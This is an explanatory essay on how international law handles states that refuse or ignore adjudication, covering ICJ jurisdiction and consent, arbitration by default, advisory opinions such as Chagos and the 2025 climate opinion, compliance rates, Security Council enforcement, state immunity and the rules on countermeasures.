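In *The United Kingdom remains a steadfast supporter of the International Court*, Britain's legal adviser, Langrish, cited her country's declaration as evidence of its support for the Court. Penny doubts that the declaration has any meaningful compulsory effect, because since 2017 Britain has required six months' notice of a claim while keeping the right to amend the declaration at once. The 2017 declaration also excludes disputes over nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have consented and take part. Britain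 added this exclusion a few months after it defeated the Marshall Islands' case on the casting vote of the Court's president.

No state can sue the United States or China under the optional clause today. A state that wanted to sue either one would need a treaty with a compromissory clause that the country had accepted, or the country's consent to the particular case.

### When the missing state is not the defendant

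Consent can be a problem even when both parties to a case have given it. In 1943 German forces took more than two tonnes of gold from Rome that belonged to Albania's national bank. After the war Britain, France and the United States had to decide who should receive it. Britain wanted it to go towards the damages Albania owed for the Corfu Channel explosions. Italy also claimed it, because Albania had nationalised the bank, which was mostly Italian-owned.

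Italy took the three governments to the Court, and all four accepted its jurisdiction for this purpose. But the judges could not decide whether Italy should have the gold without first deciding whether Albania had wronged Italy, and Albania had not consented to the Court's jurisdiction. In *Monetary Gold* (1954) they refused to rule, because Albania's legal interests would be "the very subject-matter" of the decision.

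This rule blocked Portugal's case against Australia over a 1989 agreement between Australia and Indonesia to share the oil under the sea off East Timor. Indonesia had invaded East Timor in 1975, and Portugal, the former colonial power, argued that Australia had no right to deal with Indonesia over the territory's resources. The Court held in 1995 that it could not rule on Australia's conduct without first ruling on that of Indonesia, which had not accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

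The rule did not stop Nauru from suing Australia alone, even though Britain and New Zealand had shared responsibility for administering Nauru. The Court allowed the case because it could examine Australia's conduct without first finding that the other two had broken the law. The rule causes the most difficulty when one state helps another to break an agreement. If the main offender has never consented to the Court's jurisdiction, a claimant may be unable to sue even a helper that has.

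### States that never consent

A state that never accepts a court's jurisdiction breaks no rule. Article 33 of the UN Charter requires states to seek a peaceful solution to serious disputes but lets them choose among negotiation, mediation, arbitration, courts and other means, so a government can negotiate for years without accepting adjudication.

Many international agreements have no clause that sends disputes to a court. In a 2007 article, Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, reported that only about half of a random sample of agreements in the UN's treaty collection had any provision for settling disputes. Her count includes arbitration and other procedures as well as courts, so the share that gives the International Court of Justice jurisdiction is smaller.

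Koremenos found that governments were more likely to include dispute provisions when an agreement had to deal with a difficult problem, such as a strong temptation to cheat or uncertainty about what others were doing. She therefore does not regard the missing clauses as a failure of drafting. Where neither side gains by breaking an agreement, as with a common technical standard, a court may have little to do. But some agreements with a great deal at stake also lack a dispute clause, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is why the Marshall Islands had to rely on general declarations.

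### States that consent and then block the tribunal

A reluctant state can obstruct arbitration because the parties usually have to appoint the arbitrators. In their 1947 peace treaties, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania promised to respect human rights. The United States and Britain soon accused them of breaking this promise by persecuting clergymen and political opponents. Each treaty sent unresolved disputes to a three-member commission. Each side would appoint one member, and the two sides would choose the third together. If they could not agree within a month, the UN Secretary-General would appoint the third member.

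The three accused governments refused to appoint their commission members. The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for advice, and in March 1950 the Court said they were legally obliged to make the appointments. When they still refused, the Assembly asked whether the Secretary-General could appoint the third member anyway, so that a commission of two could proceed. In July the Court said no, by eleven votes to two. He could appoint a third member only if both sides had appointed their own and then failed to agree on the third. The three governments were in breach of the treaties, but the Court said its power to interpret the treaties did not allow it to rewrite them.

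The treaties could have prevented this by letting a third party appoint an arbitrator when a state refuses to, as later treaties do. Under Annex VII of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982), an arbitral tribunal has five members. The claimant appoints one when it starts the case, and the respondent has thirty days to appoint another. If the respondent does not, the claimant can ask the president of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a standing court in Hamburg, to make the appointment. The parties choose the other three members together, and the president fills any places they cannot agree on. If the president is a national of one of the parties, the next most senior eligible judge makes the appointments.

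The Philippines used this procedure against China in January 2013, after years of conflict over reefs and fishing grounds in the South China Sea. China returned the notice and did not appoint an arbitrator, so the president of the Hamburg tribunal, Shunji Yanai, appointed one in its place and then the remaining three. China later complained that Yanai was Japanese and therefore biased, but by refusing to take part it had given up its right to appoint one arbitrator and to help choose the other three.

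Default appointment also requires someone outside the dispute who is willing to make the appointment. A standing body lacks this protection if governments must agree on its members, which is how the United States was able to block appointments to the World Trade Organization's appeal body.

### States that stay away

A state can refuse to appear before a tribunal, but the case can continue without it. Article 53 of the Court's Statute provides that if one party does not appear, the other may ask for a decision in its favour. The judges must first satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded in fact and law. Annex VII of the Law of the Sea Convention contains a similar rule. These rules give an absent state more protection than a defendant has in many domestic courts, where failing to appear means losing the case.

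The United States argued against jurisdiction in Nicaragua's case, lost in November 1984, and withdrew two months later. The judges still considered its argument that it had been defending El Salvador, and took note of a State Department publication on Nicaragua that had reached them informally. But they acknowledged that their own enquiries could not entirely make up for a missing party. Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, thought they got important facts wrong, and an American legal team might have tested the Nicaraguan evidence better than one dissenting judge could. The Court ruled against the United States in June 1986, and the United States did not comply.

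The South China Sea tribunal did more to make up for China's absence. In December 2014, China had published a paper arguing that the tribunal lacked jurisdiction because the dispute was really about sovereignty and maritime boundaries. The convention does not govern sovereignty over land, and it had allowed China to exclude boundary disputes. The tribunal treated the paper as a formal objection, held a separate hearing on it, and decided that it could classify a reef as a rock or an island without deciding who owned it. It also appointed its own experts on coral reefs and navigation, looked for old surveys in British and French archives, and sent China every document. The award of July 2016 favoured the Philippines on almost every point, and China rejected it.

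In September 2013, after Greenpeace activists tried to climb an oil platform, Russia seized their Dutch-registered ship, the *Arctic Sunrise*, and detained the thirty people on board. The Netherlands began arbitration under Annex VII of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Russia refused to take part, citing a declaration it had made when it joined the convention, which excluded disputes about law enforcement at sea. The tribunal held that the convention allowed such an exclusion only for certain matters, chiefly fishing and scientific research. It later ruled against Russia, which at first rejected the result.

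Russia also refused to pay its share of the arbitrators' fees, so the Netherlands paid both shares, as the Philippines did in its case, and the tribunal ordered Russia to repay the money. Without this arrangement, a state that could no longer stop arbitrators from being appointed could still leave them unpaid.

A state that has consented to adjudication cannot stop a ruling by refusing to cooperate, because arbitrators can be appointed by default and the case can be decided in its absence. These procedures cannot be used against a state that never consented, or one whose reservation excludes the dispute.

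### Advisory opinions

The General Assembly and the Security Council may ask the International Court of Justice for an opinion on any legal question, and some other UN bodies may ask about legal questions that arise in their own work. No state can veto a request from the Assembly, so other states with enough votes can ask the court about a government's conduct without that government's consent, although the court's opinion is not binding.

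In 1923, the Council of the League of Nations asked the Permanent Court of International Justice for an opinion on Finland's complaint that Soviet Russia had broken a promise of autonomy for Eastern Carelia, a region on their border. Russia did not belong to the League and would not take part. The judges declined to answer, by seven votes to four, because any reply would in substance have decided the dispute and they could not establish the facts without Russia.

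The International Court of Justice has been more willing than its predecessor to give advisory opinions without a state's consent. In the Peace Treaties case, it said that an opinion advises the body that asked for it, so a state's refusal to consent does not prevent the court from answering. It also said the case differed from Eastern Carelia because its answer would concern only how to set up the treaties' commissions, not whether anyone had violated human rights. The court can still refuse if an opinion would merely circumvent a state's lack of consent, but it has never refused a request from the UN General Assembly on this ground.

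The UN General Assembly can ask the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion even when a state involved has not consented to be sued, as it did over the Chagos Islands. Britain separated the islands from its colony of Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent, and removed the inhabitants to make way for an American military base. Mauritius could not sue Britain under the optional clause, because Britain excluded disputes with Commonwealth members. In 2017 Mauritius persuaded the Assembly to ask the Court whether its decolonisation had been lawful. Britain objected that this was a dispute between two states about sovereignty. In February 2019 the Court advised, by thirteen votes to one, that the decolonisation was incomplete and that Britain had to end its administration of the islands as quickly as possible.

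The dissenter, Joan Donoghue, thought that the opinion circumvented Britain's refusal to consent. She had a point, since Mauritius obtained much of what it would have sought in a lawsuit. The majority answered that decolonisation had concerned the Assembly for decades and was never just a matter between the two governments.

Two years later, Mauritius and the Maldives were in a case over their maritime boundary. The Maldives argued, citing *Monetary Gold*, that the judges could not draw a boundary around islands that Britain also claimed. A chamber of the Hamburg tribunal rejected this, holding that the Chagos opinion had legal effect even though it was not binding, and that Britain's claim was now only an assertion. In May 2025 Britain signed a treaty to hand over the islands and lease back the base for at least 99 years. Other pressures contributed, but the opinion had made Britain's legal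 position much harder to defend.

The climate opinion of 23 July 2025 began with a campaign by law students from Pacific islands. Vanuatu took up the campaign, and the Assembly requested the opinion by consensus in 2023. The Court answered unanimously. According to the Centre for International Law's *The ICT Bulletin Issue 2* (2025), it held that the climate treaties and related environmental treaties bind their parties to protect the climate from greenhouse gas emissions. It also held that customary law requires every state to prevent significant harm to the climate and to cooperate, so a state that leaves the Paris Agreement still has duties to protect the climate.

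The judges added that a breach has the usual consequences, including reparation. A claim can be brought against one polluter even though there are many, and a state may be responsible for failing to regulate private emitters. Because the obligations protect a common interest, states that have suffered no special damage may also invoke a breach. The judges did not find that any particular state had broken the law, and they did not set any sum to pay.

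On 20 May 2026 the Assembly adopted a resolution supporting the opinion by 141 votes to eight, with 28 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Iran, Israel, Belarus, Liberia and Yemen voted against it. The US delegate, Tammy Bruce, objected to "inappropriate political demands" about fossil fuels, as reported in Greek by HuffPost Greece's *Ιστορική απόφαση του ΟΗΕ*. The United States had earlier urged other governments to press Vanuatu to withdraw the resolution, according to The Indian Express' *US, Russia vote against climate resolution on greenhouse emissions at UN*. Like the opinion, the resolution is not binding.

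The opinion has so far had more effect in courtrooms than in negotiations. At the climate talks in Belém in late 2025, Saudi Arabia called any mention of it in the final texts a "red, red line", according to The Indian Express. But Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026) reports that several courts have cited it, including the one that found the Netherlands was doing too little to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. A national court does not need international consent to judge its own government. Where courts are independent and domestic law lets them use such an opinion, it can contribute to a binding order. Elsewhere, it mainly gives critics and other governments a stronger argument.

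States can also agree beforehand that an opinion will bind them. Under the 1946 convention on the UN's privileges and immunities, if the UN and a member disagree over its terms, the Court gives an opinion that both must accept as decisive. In 1999 the Court advised under this procedure that Malaysia had to protect a UN human rights expert from lawsuits over an interview he had given.

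## What happens when a state loses and does not comply?

Article 94(1) of the United Nations Charter, in *Chapter XIV*, commits every member to comply with the International Court of Justice's decision in any case to which it is a party. The losing state cannot appeal. But the Court has no officers who could seize a government's money or make its troops leave a disputed island.

Under Article 94(2) of the UN Charter, if the losing state does not comply with a judgment, the winner may turn to the Security Council, which may recommend or order measures "if it deems necessary".

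### What the Security Council can do

*Jurisdiction and Compliance in Recent Decisions of the International Court of Justice* (Llamzon, 2007) points out that only the winning state can invoke Article 94(2), and that the Council is free to do nothing. Article 94(2) also mentions only judgments, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers provisional measures, the temporary orders that protect the parties' rights while a case is pending. South Africa assumed that it does when it appealed to the Council over the Court's orders against Israel, but Verfassungsblog (2024) calls the question unsettled.

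The Council has never used this power, according to HLS PILAC's *The Relationship between the SC and the ICJ* (2024), a guide from a Harvard Law School programme. Winning states seldom ask it to. Honduras asked in January 2002, accusing El Salvador of delaying work on a border that the Court had drawn ten years earlier, but the Council ordered nothing. In 1994, after the Court had awarded Chad the Aouzou Strip, a band of desert that Libya occupied, the Council sent observers to watch the Libyan troops leave. Libya had already agreed to withdraw, so the Council did not have to force it.

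The Council also has wider powers that do not depend on a judgment. It can determine under Article 39 of the Charter that a situation is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order every UN member under Article 41 to cut trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations with a state. If it considers such measures inadequate, it can use military force under Article 42. A government that ignores a ruling on fishing rights may not threaten the peace, but the Council decides whether it does.

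Any of these measures needs nine votes in favour and no veto. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council merely recommends a way to settle it peacefully. This rule does not extend to enforcement, so a permanent member can vote down measures against itself under Article 94 as well as under Articles 41 and 42. (The Council's 2015 resolution on Iran's nuclear programme reversed the usual effect of the veto, by making sanctions return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.)

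A permanent member can also use its veto to protect other states. In December 1979 the Court ordered Iran to release the American hostages in Tehran, and a month later the Soviet Union vetoed sanctions that might have pressured Iran to comply. Webb, in *Patience and Perseverance*, calls Article 94(2) a "dead letter" in any case that involves one of the five permanent members in some way.

### What four losing states did

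The United States used its Security Council veto to block calls for it to comply with a judgment it had lost to Nicaragua. In June 1986 the Court held that the United States had to stop arming the contras and make reparation to Nicaragua, in an amount to be set later. Congress approved another $100 million for the contras that year. On 31 July the Council voted on a resolution calling for full compliance. Eleven members voted in favour, Britain, France and Thailand abstained, and the United States voted against. In October Nicaragua sought compliance again, this time relying on Article 94, and the United States cast a second veto. The General Assembly then called for compliance by 94 votes to three, but it can only make recommendations.

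Nicaragua went back to the Court in 1988 to have it set the amount of compensation, and the United States did not take part. In February 1990 Nicaraguan voters replaced the Sandinista government with one led by Violeta Chamorro, who needed American aid to rebuild the economy. The United States pressed her to give up the claim, and Nicaragua withdrew it in September 1991, before the judges had decided the amount. Congress had ended military aid to the contras in 1988, but more because of the Iran-Contra scandal and a Central American peace plan than because of the judgment.

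Britain waited 47 years for Albania to pay, even though Albania had no Security Council veto. In December 1949 the Court ordered Albania to pay £843,947 for the damage and deaths in the Corfu Channel. Albania denied that the Court had the power to set the amount and paid nothing. After the *Monetary Gold* case failed in 1954, the Albanian gold that the Allies had recovered stayed in London. Albania's communist government fell in the early 1990s, and its successor wanted the gold and normal relations with the West. In 1992 the two countries agreed that Albania would pay $2 million and Britain would stop blocking the return of the gold. Both did so in 1996. The award was worth about $2.4 million in 1949, so Albania paid most of it in nominal terms but only a small part after inflation.

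China has given up much less than Albania did. The 2016 tribunal held that Mischief Reef lies in the Philippines' exclusive economic zone, the waters in which a coastal state controls fishing and other resources, and that China had unlawfully built an artificial island there. China still has a base with a runway at the reef. The tribunal also held that China had unlawfully kept Filipino fishermen away from Scarborough Shoal. President Rodrigo Duterte, who later called the award a "piece of paper", agreed to put it aside and visited Beijing in search of investment. After his visit, some fishermen were able to return to the shoal from October 2016.

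Because this access depended on Chinese goodwill, China could restrict it again. In September 2023 the Philippine coastguard found a 300-metre floating barrier near the shoal, and a diver cut it. In August 2025 a Chinese destroyer hit a Chinese coastguard ship while both were chasing a Philippine vessel nearby. The next month China approved a nature reserve at the shoal. Ten years after the award, China has not accepted it. Under Duterte's successor, the Philippines and several of its allies cite the award as a statement of the law, which weakens China's claim but doesn't change who controls the reefs.

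Russia's conduct in the *Arctic Sunrise* case was more mixed. It freed the crew under an amnesty in December 2013 and released the ship the following year, while denying that the tribunal had any authority over Russia. In July 2017 the tribunal ordered it to pay the Netherlands €5.4 million. In May 2019 the two governments announced a settlement, under which Russia paid €2.7 million without admitting that it owed anything under the award. The sum was trivial for Russia, whereas China would have to abandon a military base to comply fully with the South China Sea award.

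### How often states comply

These four cases are famous partly because they went badly. Researchers who have reviewed the Court's judgments as a whole find higher rates of compliance, but those rates depend heavily on what they count as compliance.

In a 2004 book, the lawyer Constanze Schulte examined the Court's record up to 2003, which included 27 cases in which a judgment required a state to do something. She found that the losing state openly and deliberately disregarded the ruling in only four disputes: Corfu Channel, Nicaragua, the Tehran hostages and Iceland's fishing limits. Even in these, she noted, the loser eventually complied in part, or legal and political changes made the ruling less important.

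Paulson's *Compliance With Final Judgments of the International Court of Justice Since 1987* (2004) used a stricter test, under which a state complies if it accepts the judgment as final and performs its obligations reasonably and in good faith. *The World Court's Enforcement Dilemma* (Garay, Hathaway and Zhang, 2025) cites his finding that states complied fully with 80 per cent of decisions between 1946 and 1987, and with 60 per cent between 1987 and 2004. Schulte's result is consistent with this, since a state can fall well short of full performance without openly refusing.

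Llamzon reserves the word "defiance" for a state that rejects a judgment entirely and refuses to carry it out, and he found no such case between the Nicaragua case and 2007. He judges governments by their later conduct and gives little weight to their initial statements. If a judgment reduces tension and resolves the dispute, he counts that as compliance. This test is generous, because a dispute can also subside when the winning state gives up.

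Scholars disagree most sharply about whether late compliance counts as compliance. In October 2002 the Court awarded the Bakassi peninsula, which Nigeria occupied, to Cameroon. Nigeria objected, but after years of mediation by the UN Secretary-General it agreed in 2006 to withdraw, and its troops left that August. Tom Ginsburg and Richard McAdams treated any delay of more than a year as non-compliance, so they recorded the case as a failure, while Llamzon recorded it as a success.

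Webb's more recent count covers 20 final judgments over about a decade. She found that states complied fully with five, partly with four and not at all with four, while five required no action. She does not account for the other two. Of the 13 judgments that she classified as requiring action, states complied fully with 38 per cent and at least partly with 69 per cent.

Several of her classifications could reasonably go the other way. She counted Uganda as fully compliant when it had paid Congo the first of five instalments. She counted Japan as non-compliant because it started a new Antarctic whaling programme after the Court ended the old one. She also counted as a failure a March 2023 judgment that left Iran and the United States to negotiate compensation, though they had barely had time to start. Any count of recent judgments will look worse than a count of old ones, because some losers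 comply late.

Compliance with provisional measures is clearly worse than with final judgments. Schulte found a stark contrast between the two, although at that time many governments could argue that provisional measures were not binding. The Court rejected this argument in 2001, in Germany's case over Walter LaGrand, a German citizen whom Arizona had executed despite the Court's order to wait until it had decided the case. Garay and her co-authors cite Matei Alexianu's 2023 estimate that compliance has since been around 50 per cent and falling.

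Garay and colleagues attribute much of the decline to the kind of case that now reaches the Court. The Court ordered Myanmar in 2020 to prevent genocidal acts against the Rohingya, Russia in 2022 to suspend its invasion of Ukraine, and Israel in 2024 to prevent genocide in Gaza and halt its offensive in Rafah. Garay and colleagues describe all these orders as largely ignored. A government fighting a war has far more to lose by obeying than one arguing over a riverbank. The winners in such cases are also often weak states with little leverage.

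The ICJ's judges responded in December 2020 by providing for committees of three judges to monitor how states carry out provisional measures. The states' reports used to stay confidential, but a newer amendment requires the Court to publish at least parts of them as a general rule, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional Measures Reports* (2026). Other governments can then check a state's account against what they know.

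All these figures leave out the states that matter most here, because a study of compliance can include a state only if the Court had jurisdiction over it and ruled. Shigeru Oda, a judge at the Court, examined its cases through the end of 1999 and found 28 that one state had brought over the other's objection to jurisdiction. The Court dismissed 13 of them for lack of jurisdiction, the applicants withdrew two, and only 13 led to a judgment. Many other disputes never reached the Court because the injured state could see that it had no basis to sue.

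Among the cases that the Court did decide, compliance may also depend on how the states consented to jurisdiction. Using the data from Ginsburg and McAdams, Eric Posner and John Yoo reported compliance of 85.7 per cent where both states had agreed to submit that particular dispute (a special agreement), 60 per cent where jurisdiction came from a treaty clause, and 40 per cent where it came from the optional clause. Llamzon's stronger objection is that Ginsburg and McAdams did not explain how they classified each case. There are so few cases that reclassifying one or two would change the percentages. He also objects that three of the five most troubled judgments after Nicaragua came from special agreements, but he chose those five because they were troubled, so they cannot show how often each kind of case goes wrong.

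Webb found much higher compliance under the Law of the Sea Convention, where states appear to have complied with 14 of 15 final rulings by the Hamburg tribunal and arbitrators, the exception being the South China Sea award. She suggests that many of these disputes were technical and concerned a single issue, such as a maritime boundary or the release of a ship. The compliance rate in such disputes is weak evidence of how a state would treat a ruling if it had refused adjudication because the stakes were so high.

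### Why national courts seldom help

A state that wins a case at the International Court of Justice usually cannot enforce the judgment by asking courts in other countries to seize the loser's property there, as a company that wins a lawsuit can.

The courts of the losing state may not treat the ruling as law. In 2004 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had failed to tell 51 Mexicans on death row that they could contact their consulate, and that the United States had to review their convictions. President George W. Bush instructed state courts to do so in February 2005. Texas refused to review the murder conviction of José Medellín, who appealed to the US Supreme Court.

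In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court accepted that the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Avena* bound the United States internationally. It held by six votes to three that the judgment did not bind American courts unless Congress passed a law to implement it. Article 94(1) of the UN Charter says that a member "undertakes to comply", which the majority read as a promise of future action by the government. The majority also noted that the Charter's only remedy for non-compliance lies with the Security Council, where the United States has a veto, and reasoned that automatic enforcement by American courts would remove the option of not complying. President Bush could not make the judgment binding on those courts by his own order, and Congress passed no law in time. Texas executed Medellín on 5 August 2008, three weeks after the International Court of Justice had ordered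 a stay.

The winner could instead try to seize the loser's property abroad, but immunity from execution protects state property. This immunity is separate from immunity from suit, so a state that can be sued, for instance because it signed a commercial contract, may still be immune from execution.

In the leading case, Italian courts let Italian and Greek victims of Nazi crimes claim compensation from Germany, and allowed the Greek claimants to register a legal charge over Villa Vigoni, a German-owned cultural centre on Lake Como. Germany sued Italy, and in *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (2012) the International Court of Justice found that Italy had violated both Germany's immunity from being sued and its immunity from having property seized. A court may seize a foreign state's property only if the property serves a commercial purpose, or if the state has consented to the seizure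 or set the property aside to pay the claim. Villa Vigoni served a cultural purpose that the two governments shared. Embassies, warships and central bank reserves are normally protected too, which is one reason governments have argued for years over using Russia's frozen reserves to pay Ukraine.

Italy's government was willing to comply but, as in the Medellín case, had to contend with its own courts. In 2014 the Italian Constitutional Court refused to apply the ruling because doing so would leave the victims without any remedy. Italian judges again allowed claims and moved to seize German property in Rome, including the Goethe Institute's building. Germany brought a new case in The Hague in April 2022. The next day Italy created a fund to pay the victims itself, and Germany dropped its request for urgent measures.

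### How the Council made Iraq pay

The Security Council has once imposed reparation on a very large scale, without any court judgment. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a US-led coalition authorised by the Council drove it out the following February. In Resolution 687 of 3 April 1991, the Council affirmed that Iraq was liable for any direct loss or damage from the invasion, including environmental damage. It then created the UN Compensation Commission in Geneva to examine claims.

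Individuals, companies, governments and international organisations filed about 2.7 million claims totalling $352.5 billion. The Commission awarded $52.4 billion to about 1.5 million claimants. It dealt first with people who had fled or lost relatives, often paying them fixed sums that required little proof. Iraq had a limited role in the process, and the fifteen members of the Security Council formed the Commission's governing body.

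The money came from Iraq's oil exports, of which the Council initially claimed up to 30 per cent of the revenue. It lowered the share to 25 per cent in 2000 and to five per cent in 2003. The fund received very little in its first years because Iraq refused to sell oil on the Council's terms. Exports resumed in December 1996 under the oil-for-food programme, and buyers paid into a UN-controlled account. The Commission's share came out of that account before Iraq could spend any of the money. Kuwait received the last payment in January 2022.

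The Council could do this because Iraq had lost a war and had to accept Resolution 687 to get a formal ceasefire. An embargo was already in place, so the Council could set the terms of Iraq's oil sales. Oil exports also provided a steady income that outsiders could intercept. After the American-led invasion of 2003, new Iraqi governments kept paying, partly because they wanted the Council to lift its remaining restrictions. All five permanent members also voted for Resolution 687. If Iraq had been a permanent member, or if one had chosen to protect it, a single veto could have blocked the Commission's creation.

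## What may the injured state do by itself?

Iraq paid compensation for invading Kuwait because the Security Council controlled its oil revenue. An injured state that cannot count on the Council has to act on its own. It can begin with retorsion (unfriendly but lawful acts, such as recalling its ambassador), which international law hardly restricts. But states with close ties have usually signed trade, aviation and investment agreements with each other, and most forms of serious economic pressure would breach one of them.

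Article 22 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility allows an injured state to break an international agreement as a countermeasure against a state that broke international law first. Articles 49 to 53 set the conditions and limits, several of which come from older disputes.

### Naulilaa and the ban on force

In October 1914, Portuguese soldiers at Naulilaa, a post in southern Angola, shot dead a German official and two officers who had crossed the border from German South West Africa. Portugal was still neutral in the First World War. German troops then attacked several Portuguese posts, including Naulilaa.

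Germany defended the attacks as reprisals, the older term for countermeasures, which at that time could include force. The arbitrators rejected this defence in 1928. The shooting had resulted from a misunderstanding, made worse by a poor interpreter, so Portugal had not broken the law. Germany had also attacked without first asking for redress. Even if Portugal had been in the wrong, the arbitrators thought the attacks were out of all proportion to the shooting at the post.

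Their tests have survived, but a state may no longer use force even if it meets them. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force, and Article 50 of the Commission's articles confirms that countermeasures may not violate this ban. A state may defend itself against an armed attack, but a broken treaty is not in itself an armed attack, so the injured state may not bomb a factory or blockade a port to enforce one. In the Corfu Channel case, Britain's navy swept the channel without Albania's consent three weeks after the mines killed its sailors, to collect mines as evidence. The International Court of Justice held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty and rejected Britain's defence of self-help, although Albania had done the greater wrong.

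### The conditions

A countermeasure must aim to make the other state stop its breach and repair the damage; it may not lawfully aim to punish. The International Law Commission (2001) explains in its commentary that an injured state may continue countermeasures after the breach has ended if the wrongdoer refuses to pay. Otherwise a government could do its damage quickly, stop, and avoid any response. But once the wrongdoer has stopped and paid, the lack of an apology would hardly ever justify countermeasures.

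Under Article 52, before taking countermeasures, the injured state must call on the other state to comply, announce the countermeasures and offer to negotiate. It can do all this in quick succession. In urgent cases it may act before the announcement and the offer, because a government that expects a freeze on its foreign bank accounts can quickly empty them.

The injured state may withhold something different in kind from what it lost. A state that loses fishing rights, for example, may suspend the other state's landing rights for aircraft. The injured state might have already carried out its side of the bargain or have nothing comparable to withhold, and copying a breach such as the torture of prisoners would be monstrous. The Commission adds, however, that a response in the same field is more likely to be proportionate.

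The injured state may target only the wrongdoer. Suppose it closes its roads to the wrongdoer's lorries, and a trader in a third country goes bankrupt because her goods were on those lorries. Her government has no legal complaint unless it had its own agreement with the injured state about those roads. If it did, the closure is lawful towards the wrongdoer but unlawful towards the third country.

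Proportionality is the condition that judges have examined most closely. Article 51 requires a countermeasure to be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the seriousness of the breach and the rights at stake. Czechoslovakia failed this test when it diverted the Danube. After Hungary abandoned its part of their joint dam project, Czechoslovakia built a substitute on its own territory, and in October 1992 it began diverting 80 to 90 per cent of the river into a canal that returned the water downstream.

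In *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), the International Court of Justice found that Hungary had broken the treaty first and that Czechoslovakia had asked Hungary to resume work. But it held that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube was disproportionate, because Czechoslovakia had taken sole control of a shared river and deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water, with continuing effects on the ecology of the riverbank. The judges did not weigh Czechoslovakia's financial losses on the dams against the value of the water, because the kind of right Hungary had lost mattered more to them than the amount of money.

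Article 49 also requires the injured state, as far as possible, to choose measures that it can undo, and Article 53 requires it to stop them once the other side has complied. Freezing a bank account meets the first requirement, but giving the money away may not. American courts have let victims of terrorism collect damages from Iranian state assets, and several commentators argued that the United States could not defend this as a countermeasure because it was irreversible. Damrosch thinks these commentators read the Commission's articles as if they were a treaty. In her view, the articles give sensible guidance on what makes a countermeasure legitimate, but their limits on countermeasures are uneasy compromises and in some respects stricter than the limits states observe in practice. The International Court of Justice did not settle the question because the United States relied on other defences.

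### What no state may suspend

Besides the ban on force, Article 50 protects fundamental human rights, the humanitarian rules that forbid reprisals against people such as prisoners of war, and all other peremptory norms. These are rules that states may not depart from even by treaty. A government may not starve another state's people to make their rulers keep an agreement. Broad economic measures can unintentionally come close to this. In October 2018 the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to make exceptions to its Iran sanctions for food, medicine and aircraft spare parts. Damrosch notes that this was not strictly a countermeasures case, but she thinks the same considerations apply.

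The injured state must also leave diplomats, embassies and their archives inviolable. It may break off relations or expel an ambassador, but it may not arrest him. The Commission observes that diplomats would otherwise be "resident hostages" for whatever their governments had done, and that two states in a serious dispute need someone to talk to. The injured state also may not suspend a procedure for settling the dispute, such as an arbitration clause.

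### Pan Am and the smaller aircraft

In 1978, a dispute between the United States and France gave arbitrators the chance to apply most of these conditions. Their award, which the United Nations published as *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978), is unusual because the state that had acted by itself won.

Under a 1946 agreement and an exchange of notes in 1960, American airlines could fly from the West Coast to Paris by way of London, and French airlines could fly to Los Angeles by way of Montreal. Pan Am stopped flying the route to Paris in 1975. In February 1978 it told the French authorities that it would resume in May, with six flights a week in each direction. Passengers would cross the Atlantic in a Boeing 747 and change in London to a smaller Boeing 727. Pan Am could not pick up new passengers in London for Paris, so it expected to need fewer seats on the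 last leg.

France refused. The agreement had rules about changing to an aircraft of a different size within France or the United States, but didn't mention doing so in another country. France concluded that an airline could not do it there, and the United States disagreed. Pan Am flew anyway. On 1 and 2 May the French police only wrote reports, but on 3 May they surrounded the aircraft at Orly airport and told the captain to return to London with everyone still on board. Pan Am then suspended the service.

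On 4 May the United States proposed binding arbitration, provided that Pan Am could fly in the meantime. On 9 May the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American regulator, ordered two French airlines to submit their timetables. On 13 May France accepted arbitration in principle but objected to the order and wanted to negotiate first. On 31 May the Board issued a second order, which would have stopped Air France's three weekly flights between Los Angeles and Paris from 12 July for as long as France kept Pan Am out.

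The order never took effect. Lawyers for the two governments met in Washington and Paris and signed an arbitration agreement on 11 July, the day before the deadline. The United States cancelled its orders. France let Pan Am make 95 flights in each direction before 10 December, about three-quarters of the number it would have made at six a week. The arbitrators had until that date to decide and finished on 9 December.

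By two votes to one, the arbitrators held that Pan Am could change aircraft in London as long as the journey remained one continuous service. They also advised, unanimously, that the United States had been entitled to act as it did. They considered this separately from whether France was in breach, and wrote that each state "establishes for itself its legal situation" towards others. The Commission rejects the reading that an honest belief in the other side's breach is enough, and points out that France had in fact broken the agreement.

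France objected only to the change of aircraft, while the Board would have closed Air France's route to Los Angeles altogether. The arbitrators thought that comparing the airlines' potential losses was not enough to judge proportionality. France had taken a position of principle about aircraft changes in third countries, and the United States had aviation agreements with many other governments that might take the same position. Given this, the American response did not seem "clearly disproportionate". The arbitrators admitted that this was a very rough judgment and that neither side had given them enough evidence for a better one.

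Paul Reuter, the French arbitrator, accepted this reasoning but had serious doubts about the result. He wanted to weigh questions of principle by their probable effects. His caution seems right, because the majority's approach favours states with many agreements. A country with aviation treaties all over the world can always claim far more harm from a precedent than a country with two such treaties can.

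The arbitrators also saw how easily the dispute could have escalated. They called countermeasures "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party", and wanted states to use them with great moderation and a real effort to settle. But they would not ban countermeasures during negotiations, especially where the acting state also offered a faster way to resolve the dispute. Here the threat came with an offer to arbitrate and a fixed date, and the two sides reached an agreement in under six weeks. The case does not show that the threat was necessary, since France had accepted the principle of arbitration before the Board issued its second order. The threat may, however, have made France more willing to let Pan Am fly while the arbitrators deliberated.

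### When a court already has the dispute

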